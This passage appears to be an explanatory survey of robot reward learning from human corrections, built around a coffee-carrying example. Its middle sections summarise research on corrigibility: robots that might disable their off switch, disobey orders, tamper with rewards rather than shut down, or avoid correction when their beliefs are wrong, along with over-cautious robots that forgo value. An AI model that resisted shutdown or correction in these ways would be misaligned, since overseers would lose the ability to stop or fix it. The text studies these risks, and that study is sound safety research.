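The formula would also need changing for the coffee task, because dividing lowers a positive value but raises a negative one. With λ = 2 and α = 0.5, a route with a value of −1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.37 would score −0.75, ahead of a wide detour whose value is known to be −1.00. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

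### What caution costs

A cautious robot also avoids things the person would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Singha found that very strong discounting made the agent reluctant to explore and lowered its returns.

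Caution can sacrifice substantial reward even in a small decision. The earlier robot goes around the table because of a standard deviation of 0.724, although crossing is worth 0.1 more on average. Going around spares the 45% of users who would have disliked the crossing an average loss of 0.54, but it denies the other 55% an average gain of 0.62. With no more corrections to change its estimate, the robot will make the same choice on every later trip.

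Caution also depends on having a safe alternative. If something blocked the wide detour in the first example, the robot would have to choose between a worst case of −1.39 over the laptop and one of −1.36 across the table. It would cross the table, although the mean weights slightly favour the laptop route, and its risk would be nearly the same either way.

For these reasons, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the posterior to be most useful for asking the designer further questions. In the crossing example, a truthful answer before the user left would raise the cautious robot's average reward per trip from 0 to 0.34.

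## Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

The methods so far assume that the robot lets the user correct it. An arm under impedance control yields to a push whatever its reward weights are. But a robot that plans for reward could choose a route beyond the user's reach, or disable its own stop button, if doing so raised its expected reward. The robot's uncertainty about the weights partly determines whether it has a reason to leave the user in control.

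### Russell's argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this case in his book *Human Compatible*, which Rohin Shah summarized for the Alignment Newsletter. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to keep running, because it can't achieve the objective if it is switched off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A person who tries to stop the machine is therefore an obstacle to its objective, even if its designers gave it the wrong one.

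Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The assistance games described earlier, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), express these principles mathematically. In these games, a correction gives the robot information about the preferences it is trying to satisfy, so a robot that blocked the correction would lose that information.

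### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, test this reasoning in a small model. Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee across the table. It has three options:

- cross at once, without giving the user a chance to intervene;
- announce the crossing and wait, so that the user can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

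Let U be the value of the crossing to the user. The argument for waiting has three premises. First, the robot's payoff is the user's payoff, so it gains nothing from a crossing that the user dislikes. Second, the robot doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. Third, the user is rational, and so allows the crossing if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never worse than crossing without waiting, which gives U, or not crossing, which gives 0. Waiting is strictly better than both on average if the robot gives some probability to both signs of U.

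The premise about the user's decision is essential. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the average value of U, so it could not be worth more than the better of crossing and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Soares and others, who tried to modify a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, that modification could make the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

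Suppose the crossing is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Wait for an informed user | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |

The robot gains 0.8 by waiting, for the same reason that it gained from asking the user about the table in the earlier example.

A robot that keeps only the most probable value (the MAP estimate) scores both crossing and waiting at 2, because it expects the user to agree. Any small penalty for waiting then makes it cross at once. Replacing the MAP estimate with the posterior mean doesn't help, since the robot would then score both at 0.4.

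### Users who make mistakes

Now suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the crossing is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − q) × 2 − 0.4 × q × 2 = 1.2 − 2q

Waiting is worth more than the 0.4 from crossing at once only if q, the probability that the user is wrong, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the crossing is bad. If the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the crossing is more likely good than bad, it should wait exactly when the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the off-switch game in a similar way, using one probability that the person prefers the action and another that the person acts rationally.

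| Probability that crossing is bad | Loss if it is bad | Cross at once | Wait | Robot waits if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 2q | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 − 2q | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.9 − 2.9q | 0.34 |

As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes by the user. Its tolerance also depends on the stakes. In the last row, a bad crossing would ruin a laptop, so a robot that is 95% sure the crossing is fine should still wait for a user who is wrong a third of the time.

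Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the user allows the action and π′(U) is the slope of that function, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

P(correction) is the probability that the user overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those overrides were random. The first term is what it gains because they depend on U, and it is large if the robot is uncertain and the user's choices respond strongly to U. In the researchers' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is small because the car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would provide almost no information about whether something was wrong.

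In the researchers' calculations, the robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the correct posterior, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more likely to wait but worse at judging which action to propose, and it reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Deference with learned preferences

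The off-switch game assumes a belief about U without specifying its source. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn this belief from the person's choices between pairs of options. The robot then decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the existing one, or let the person decide. The person sometimes chooses wrongly between options of similar value.

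They prove that when people make such errors, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. If communication carries a penalty, this is true even with a perfectly rational person, as in the example of the small penalty for waiting. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, using either a MAP estimate or one of three approximations to the full posterior. The robot never deferred when it used the MAP estimate, but it sometimes did with each of the three approximations, which led to fairly similar decisions.

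The result for the MAP estimate followed from the proof. The more informative finding is that a rough posterior was nearly as good as an accurate one. Even the simplest of the three, a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, made the robot defer in some cases. However, the analysis assumes that the person and the robot share the same prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They also treat every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, including decisions to do nothing.

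### Orders the user has already given

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for a decision that the user hasn't made yet. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is about a robot that has already received an order and can choose whether to follow it. The robot treats the order as evidence about the reward weights, updates its estimate, and takes the best action under the new estimate.

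Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.05 that crossing the table is bad, and a user who errs 10% of the time tells it to stop. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.32. Crossing still has an expected value of about 0.71, so the robot ignores the order. If the user repeated the order and errors in the two orders were independent, the probability would rise to 0.81 and the robot would stop.

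Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. They compare it with the autonomy advantage, the extra reward the robot obtains over one that always obeys. A robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If its model is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns the weights, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best. The robot can gain more when the person is less rational, but doing so takes longer because the person's orders are noisier evidence about the weights.

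Each round is independent of the next, so the best robot in this setting uses only the posterior mean, as in the earlier argument about single decisions.

The maximum likelihood estimate, another point estimate, makes the robot more obedient at first. It is the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable, ignoring the prior. In the crossing example, an order to stop is more probable if crossing is bad, so a robot using this estimate concludes that crossing is bad and stops, no matter how unlikely it thought that was before the order. Milli and colleagues prove that if any estimate leads the robot to follow the first order, the maximum likelihood estimate does too, provided the weights can be large enough. The posterior mean and the MAP estimate don't have this property, because a strong prior can outweigh the order.

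In this model, a wrong assumption about how noisy the person's choices are also does not affect the maximum likelihood robot's actions, because changing the assumed noise only multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number. A robot that uses the posterior mean may act differently, because the assumed noise affects how it balances the prior against the orders. Using a full posterior therefore does not always make a robot more deferential, although the maximum likelihood robot's extra obedience fades as orders accumulate.

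Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot, while robots with extra features obeyed more and still ended up with the full autonomy advantage. In the coffee task, a robot with no table feature might find no weights that explain an order to go around the table, and so treat it as a mistake.

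A robot can partly detect this problem. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should follow almost any first order. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one had that order come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it kept obeying from then on. This improved its performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were missing.

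### When the robot has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is uncertain defers less as it learns. The comparison below uses a crossing with a mean value of 1 and a user who judges its value with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Wait | Cross at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that instead of accepting correction, a capable machine can refuse to be switched off, keep gathering information about what people want, and then act on what it has learned. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and Russell's replies.

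In the original crossing example, waiting for a user with an error rate of 0.1 is worth 1.0. Suppose the robot could instead block the switch, stand still, and learn the true value of U by watching the user. This would be worth 1.2 before accounting for the delay, so the robot would prefer it if the delay reduced that value by less than 0.2. The full posterior gives the robot a reason to seek information, but not necessarily from the user's decision about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is the only source of information in their game, and that other sources could give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

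Shah doesn't find this obviously bad, because the robot does nothing until it has worked out how to be useful. He argues that the objection matters only if the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If they are right, a robot with nothing left to learn knows what people want and acts on it. In the crossing example, it would cross only when the user wanted it to.

Russell answers that the machine should never give zero probability to any hypothesis about human preferences. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may require too much computation.

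In the 2022 exchange, Russell also argued that designing a method to learn human values is real progress, even though the method still has to be right. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences would be much simpler than a full description of them. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong preferences, the machine will extract the information it needs from people and then pursue the wrong preferences anyway. Russell maintained that a machine starting from a weak prior and gradually converging would let people switch it off.

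Much of this disagreement is about whether designers can provide a good enough prior and model of human behaviour. Suppose a robot believes that a crossing has a 0.05 probability of being bad, but 30% of crossings of this kind are actually bad. If the user errs 10% of the time, the robot crosses without waiting for the user and earns an average reward of 0.8, whereas waiting would have earned 1.2. Crossing without waiting would have been the right decision if the robot's estimate were accurate.

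### Uncertainty about the wrong things

A robot can be very uncertain about the weights and still have no reason to accept correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with one unknown weight that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which the robot doesn't consider possible.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 1 |
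|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Its value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Value of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot doesn't know the weight, but it prefers the risky action under both possible values. An instruction can only alter the probabilities of those values, so it can't change the robot's choice. The fault and a weight of 1 occur together 5% of the time and cause a loss of 50, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The maximum gain in the game is 2, so its expected value is negative whatever the person does. An ordinary shutdown instruction doesn't help, since the faulty robot ignores that too.

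If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can obtain an average reward of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the instruction works if it can. A large reward for shutting down removes this incentive, but then a correctly working robot also shuts down and produces nothing. Carey also tries giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if the robot gets slightly less reward for avoiding the button than for leaving it alone, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

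Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for when other parts of the system have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being correct. He recommends a small override module that engineers can verify separately, along with a learning system that has no incentive to remove it. He leaves open how to build such a system. Impedance control gives a robot arm a limited form of this override.

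Shah agrees that a robot with wrong beliefs about the reward would probably disobey. He finds Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections worrying if designers can't specify even a reasonable prior over rewards, which he considers a strong claim. But Carey's example needs only a single sign error, and he suggests a faulty prior would cause similar problems.

### Accepting correction without uncertainty

Some recent work looks for other reasons to accept shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves that an agent that simply maximizes expected reward can prefer tampering with the reward to shutting down, even when it is uncertain about the state of the world. In the proof's setting, shutting down gives zero reward forever, while tampering gives a large positive reward at every later step. Tampering is therefore better in every state the agent considers possible,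 so the agent's uncertainty makes no difference.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi's alternative is a lexicographic utility framework, which ranks objectives so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. The framework provably satisfies a set of criteria for accepting correction without requiring uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* doesn't rely on such uncertainty either, and studies when to use human oversight if people can check only some of an agent's decisions.

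The same work reports that Garber and colleagues (2025) extended the off-switch game to cases where the person and the machine have different information, and found that even a machine with the right objective can then resist shutdown. For example, a robot's camera might show that someone has cleared the papers from a table, while the user, in another room, thinks the papers are still there. If the robot can't tell the user, it may expect even a careful user to stop it from crossing the table, though crossing would now be harmless.

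*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The agent would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it would have no reason to prevent a shutdown that shortened its trajectory, even if it were certain of its objective. But a push that moves the cup off the table may not change the trajectory's length, so neutrality about length would not by itself make the robot accept that correction.

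## When the robot is confident and wrong

A posterior describes the robot's uncertainty about which of its candidate rewards is right, but not the chance that all of them are wrong. The methods for asking questions, planning cautiously and deferring to the user all rely on the posterior, so they can fail if the robot's model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't include the person's real reward or the way they really give corrections.

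### Two corrections that contradict each other

Suppose a Kalman filter starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the table weight, and each correction gives a reading of the weight with noise variance 0.1. The user pulls the cup over the table on one trip, which gives a reading of +1, and pushes it away on the next, which gives −1. Each reading adds 10 to the inverse of the variance:

variance = 1 / (1 + 10 + 10) ≈ 0.048

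mean = (10 × 1 − 10 × 1) / 21 = 0

If both readings had been +1, the mean would have been 0.95, but the variance would still have been 0.048, because the covariance update does not contain the correction itself.

The user may have been consistent. Perhaps they like an empty cup to cross the table (a weight of +1) and dislike it when the cup is full (a weight of −1). The robot has no feature for whether the cup is full, so it estimates a single weight of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Both of the user's real weights are more than four standard deviations from that estimate.

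The narrow posterior also makes the robot less careful. Suppose again that crossing the table saves 0.3 in path length and adds 1 to the table count. Before the corrections, a robot that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean reward would have scored the crossing at −0.7 and gone around. Now it scores the crossing at +0.08 and carries a full cup across. It also estimates that a truthful answer about the table weight is worth only 0.008. If half of the cups are full, knowing which ones are full would actually be worth 0.35 per trip.

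The filter calculates the difference between the predicted and actual readings, which could reveal the problem. After the first correction, it predicts a second reading of 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The actual reading is 4.4 standard deviations lower, and a difference that large would occur about once in 80,000 times if the model were right. The filter uses this difference to update the mean but leaves the noise variance fixed. If the robot also estimated the noise variance from the readings, the best-fitting value would be about 1.4 instead of 0.1, and the variance of the weight would be 0.41 instead of 0.048.

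### Estimating whether any reward fits

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed a similar idea for physical corrections. In its example, a user pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations. It points out that methods that track uncertainty, including Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, estimate which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is.

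Their method adds a confidence parameter β to the robot's model of the person. For a demonstration, written here in terms of reward instead of cost, the model is

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ, β)

When β is 0, every trajectory is equally probable, whatever the weights. When β is large, the person almost always chooses a trajectory close to the best one. Since β and θ appear only as a product, the researchers require θ to have length one so that β has a consistent meaning.

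The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over θ and β. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot assigns high probability to those weights together with a high β. If no weights explain it, only low values of β make the demonstration reasonably probable. At low β, all weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so the demonstration hardly changes the robot's beliefs about the weights.

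The researchers calculated this distribution for 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, using 1,500 sample trajectories to approximate Z. This calculation is practical after a demonstration but too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections they estimated β first, without considering every possible θ.

The robot bends its planned path in response to the push u and calculates the new feature counts, as in the preference perceptron. It then searches for the smallest push, u\*, that would have produced the same counts. If the person used much more force than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. For a push with k dimensions, the model makes the probability of u proportional to

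β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where λ sets how much effort matters. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the most probable β:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Suppose a push has a sideways part and a downward part, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. Pushing straight down is the most efficient way to change the height.

| Push (sideways, down) | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
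|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down (1, 3) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Mostly sideways (3, 1) | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Mostly sideways, a third of the force (1, 0.33) | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1 |

The estimate correctly distinguishes the first two pushes. But the last push gets the same score as the first, even though it has the same direction as the second, because the formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms rather than relative to the strength of the push. A gentle push can therefore score as well explained even when it isn't.

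The robot next converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. To do this, it uses data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the perceptron's step by a factor p:

θ_new = θ_old + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The factor p depends on this probability and on how well the change in feature counts fits the new weights. When p is 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary perceptron update, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. Because p depends on the new weights, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

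This version keeps only a point estimate of the weights, so a robot can lower its confidence in its list of features without storing a covariance. However, it calculates β̂ separately for each push. In the example of the full and empty cups, the user might push straight towards the table and then straight away from it. Both pushes would be efficient, so β̂ would be high for each. To detect the contradiction from β, the robot would have to look for weights that explain both pushes together, as the joint distribution does.

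### Tests with people

In the test with demonstrations, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When Bobu and colleagues asked participants to avoid the laptop, the robot learned the correct weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for all weights. The researchers had hoped for both results.

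Two other cases were less successful. With a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other participants took a more direct path over the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it learned from all 12 demonstrations together. Demonstrations from a single user who always kept the cup away from the laptop would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, if every cup during training in the coffee task were full, the corrections would agree with each other and the robot would learn a precise table weight that was wrong for empty cups.

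In the remaining case, participants had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but defined the best motion as dropping to the table immediately and staying there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked to the robot like a poor attempt. All 12 demonstrations together still led it to the right weights.

The researchers then recorded single corrections from 12 more people while the robot followed a fixed path. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person wanted to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes about a missing feature still changed the counts of the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person didn't intend.

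Another experiment with 12 people compared the full method with the ordinary update, which treats every push as reliable. The robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the relevant feature. Regret here means the difference in feature counts between the robot's motion and the desired one.

| Effect of estimating β | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
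|---|---|---|
| Regret | No clear difference (p = 0.999) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No clear difference (p = 0.158) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning. The reported p-value of 0.0046 doesn't match the printed test statistic, which gives about 0.02, but both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants noticed no clear difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This is reasonable, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but does not teach it what they want.

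The method also needs calibration data, and the researchers had to tune one of its constants by hand. They list two deeper limitations. First, a robot with many features can nearly always find one that seems to explain a push, so it needs more varied corrections to detect that none of them is right. Second, a low β could mean either that a feature is missing or that the robot's model of how people push is wrong. These problems need different responses, because adding a feature would not fix a wrong model of how people push.

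### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low confidence could ignore the push or ask the user to explain it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for "feature traces", in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance.

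The robot trains a neural network φ to give each state s of the arm and objects a value between 0 and 1. It assumes that earlier states in a trace usually have higher values than later ones:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, provides 741 such comparisons, so ten traces provide more than 7,000. The training also encourages all traces to start at similar values and end at similar values. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and learns from the original push again, this time with a feature that can explain it.

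The researchers compared this with learning a neural-network reward directly from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, an expert's traces produced a more accurate reward than demonstrations for every amount of data tested. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. Rewards that used these features were still more accurate than rewards from expert demonstrations on a real arm.

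However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the new feature's weight, and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. People who intervene at home would first have to work out what was bothering them, which could be something as vague as comfort. A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also applies traces to learning from demonstrations. In that setting, the person teaches each feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them.

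Traces can't teach a robot about something it doesn't measure. The network's inputs were the positions of the arm's joints, the positions of the objects, and the orientation of the gripper. A full cup and an empty cup in the same place would give the network identical inputs, so no trace could teach the robot to treat them differently.

### Editing the scene instead of the motion

In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues proposed FERRET, a method that also lets people teach features by changing the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion is fixed, its length, speed and posture can't explain the person's changes. The method also gives the robot labels for each object, such as whether a cup is open.

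One version of FERRET, the relational model, describes each object by its position relative to the gripper. Moving a laptop to the left then has the same effect as moving the gripper to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace. Two other versions use a graph neural network, which learns the relations between objects itself. The researchers compared all three with the earlier trace method in three simulated scenarios.

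| Scenario | Traces that moved the robot | Traces that moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | All four models learned the feature | Only the relational model learned it consistently |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | No model linked the feature to the laptop | The relational model came close to the correct feature |
| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models came closest to ignoring the laptop with a closed cup | Not tested |

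With scene edits, the graph models learned to avoid too large an area. The earlier method did badly because its inputs contained too little information about the scene. In the open-cup scenario, it had no input that distinguished the two cups, so it learned the same feature for both.

The open-cup scenario most resembles the full-cup problem. The robot could separate the two conditions only because the researchers had already labelled cups as open or closed, and they added traces showing that the laptop didn't matter with a closed cup. The model still couldn't represent a user's preference that depends on a property nobody labelled.

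The experiments show that scene edits can teach a feature, but without a user study, they don't show that people would find these edits natural or make them accurately. The researchers plan a user study to find out when people choose to correct the robot rather than the scene. They also plan to learn feature weights from edits that make a motion only just acceptable.

### Errors in the model of the person

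A robot can have the right features and still learn the wrong weights if it misunderstands how people act. Suppose a user looks only a few centimetres ahead and lets the cup move towards the laptop until the two are close. A robot that assumes people consider the whole route will conclude that this user hardly minds the cup being near the laptop.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the effect of such mistakes. They compared a robot with the correct model of each simulated person's irrationality to one that always assumed the Boltzmann model of human choice. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. So a person who reliably makes a known mistake can be easier to learn from than the robot's wrong model would suggest.

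No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model can distort the learned weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the robot expects.

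The discouraging result applies whenever people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose weights the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two weight vectors. The observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on unlucky data.

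Hong and colleagues construct such a person by making them unusually fond of the exact actions the robot observed. In the coffee task, the person might strongly favour moving the cup by almost exactly 12 cm. If the favoured range is narrow enough, it hardly affects the overall divergence. But the robot's estimate depends on the probability density at the observed actions, where the model is very wrong. The researchers consider this kind of person unlikely in practice.

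The encouraging result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least a constant c as the weights change. This excludes, for example, an action that is attractive when a weight is low, unattractive when it is moderate, and attractive again when it is high. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × KL divergence

With unlimited data, the robot chooses the weights that give the observed actions the highest average log-probability. This average exceeds the one under the true weights by at most the KL divergence, because no model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than their actual probabilities do. If the true weights are a distance d from the chosen ones, the curvature makes their average log-probability lower by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 cannot exceed the KL divergence.

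The size of c depends on the situation. In the exponential model, the curvature is the covariance of the feature counts, which also measures how much a correction reveals. In the earlier example where a user could lower the laptop and table counts separately, each count had a variance of 0.04, so c is at most 0.04. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 would allow a typical error of about 0.7 in the weights. If the available options differed twice as much, c could be four times larger and the limit on the error would fall to about 0.35. If the two counts always changed together, c would be zero and the KL divergence would not limit the error.

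Informative situations therefore speed up learning and also make the robot less sensitive to mistakes in its model of the person. But the theorem covers only point estimates. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), who show that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions in Bayesian inference, so keeping the whole posterior would not remove the problem.

In their experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the estimated reward. One experiment used data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gradually changed the robot's model of them from a near-perfect player to this network. As the model changed, the robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved.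 But each experiment had only one unknown number, so none tested whether errors in the human model could make the robot attribute a person's behavior to the wrong feature.

### When behaviour fits more than one explanation

Hong and colleagues also assume that the data can identify the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that it often can't, even with unlimited data. A robot that can't separate the laptop weight from the table weight may still plan well as long as nobody moves the laptop.

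The ambiguity is worse when the robot also has to learn how the person makes decisions. A user who pushes the cup away from the laptop might dislike the laptop route and act sensibly, or might like that route and consistently do the opposite of what they want. In the β model for demonstrations, changing the sign of both β and θ leaves every probability the same, so no demonstration could distinguish these explanations. The method avoids the problem by assuming that β is never negative, which is reasonable for people but isn't learned from the data.

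Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't rely on simplicity to choose the right explanation. For example, the two explanations of the push differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple, but they rank the routes in opposite orders.

Milder versions of this problem are realistic, even if few designers would seriously consider a user who always does the opposite of what they want. A user who keeps pulling the cup towards their own body may like having it close, or may find pulling easier than pushing. In the simulation of one-at-a-time learning, the researchers had programmed the pull as a bias. With a real user, fifty more corrections of the same kind could make the posterior very narrow without showing which explanation was right. Asking the user would probably help more,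 if the robot can assume the answer is honest.
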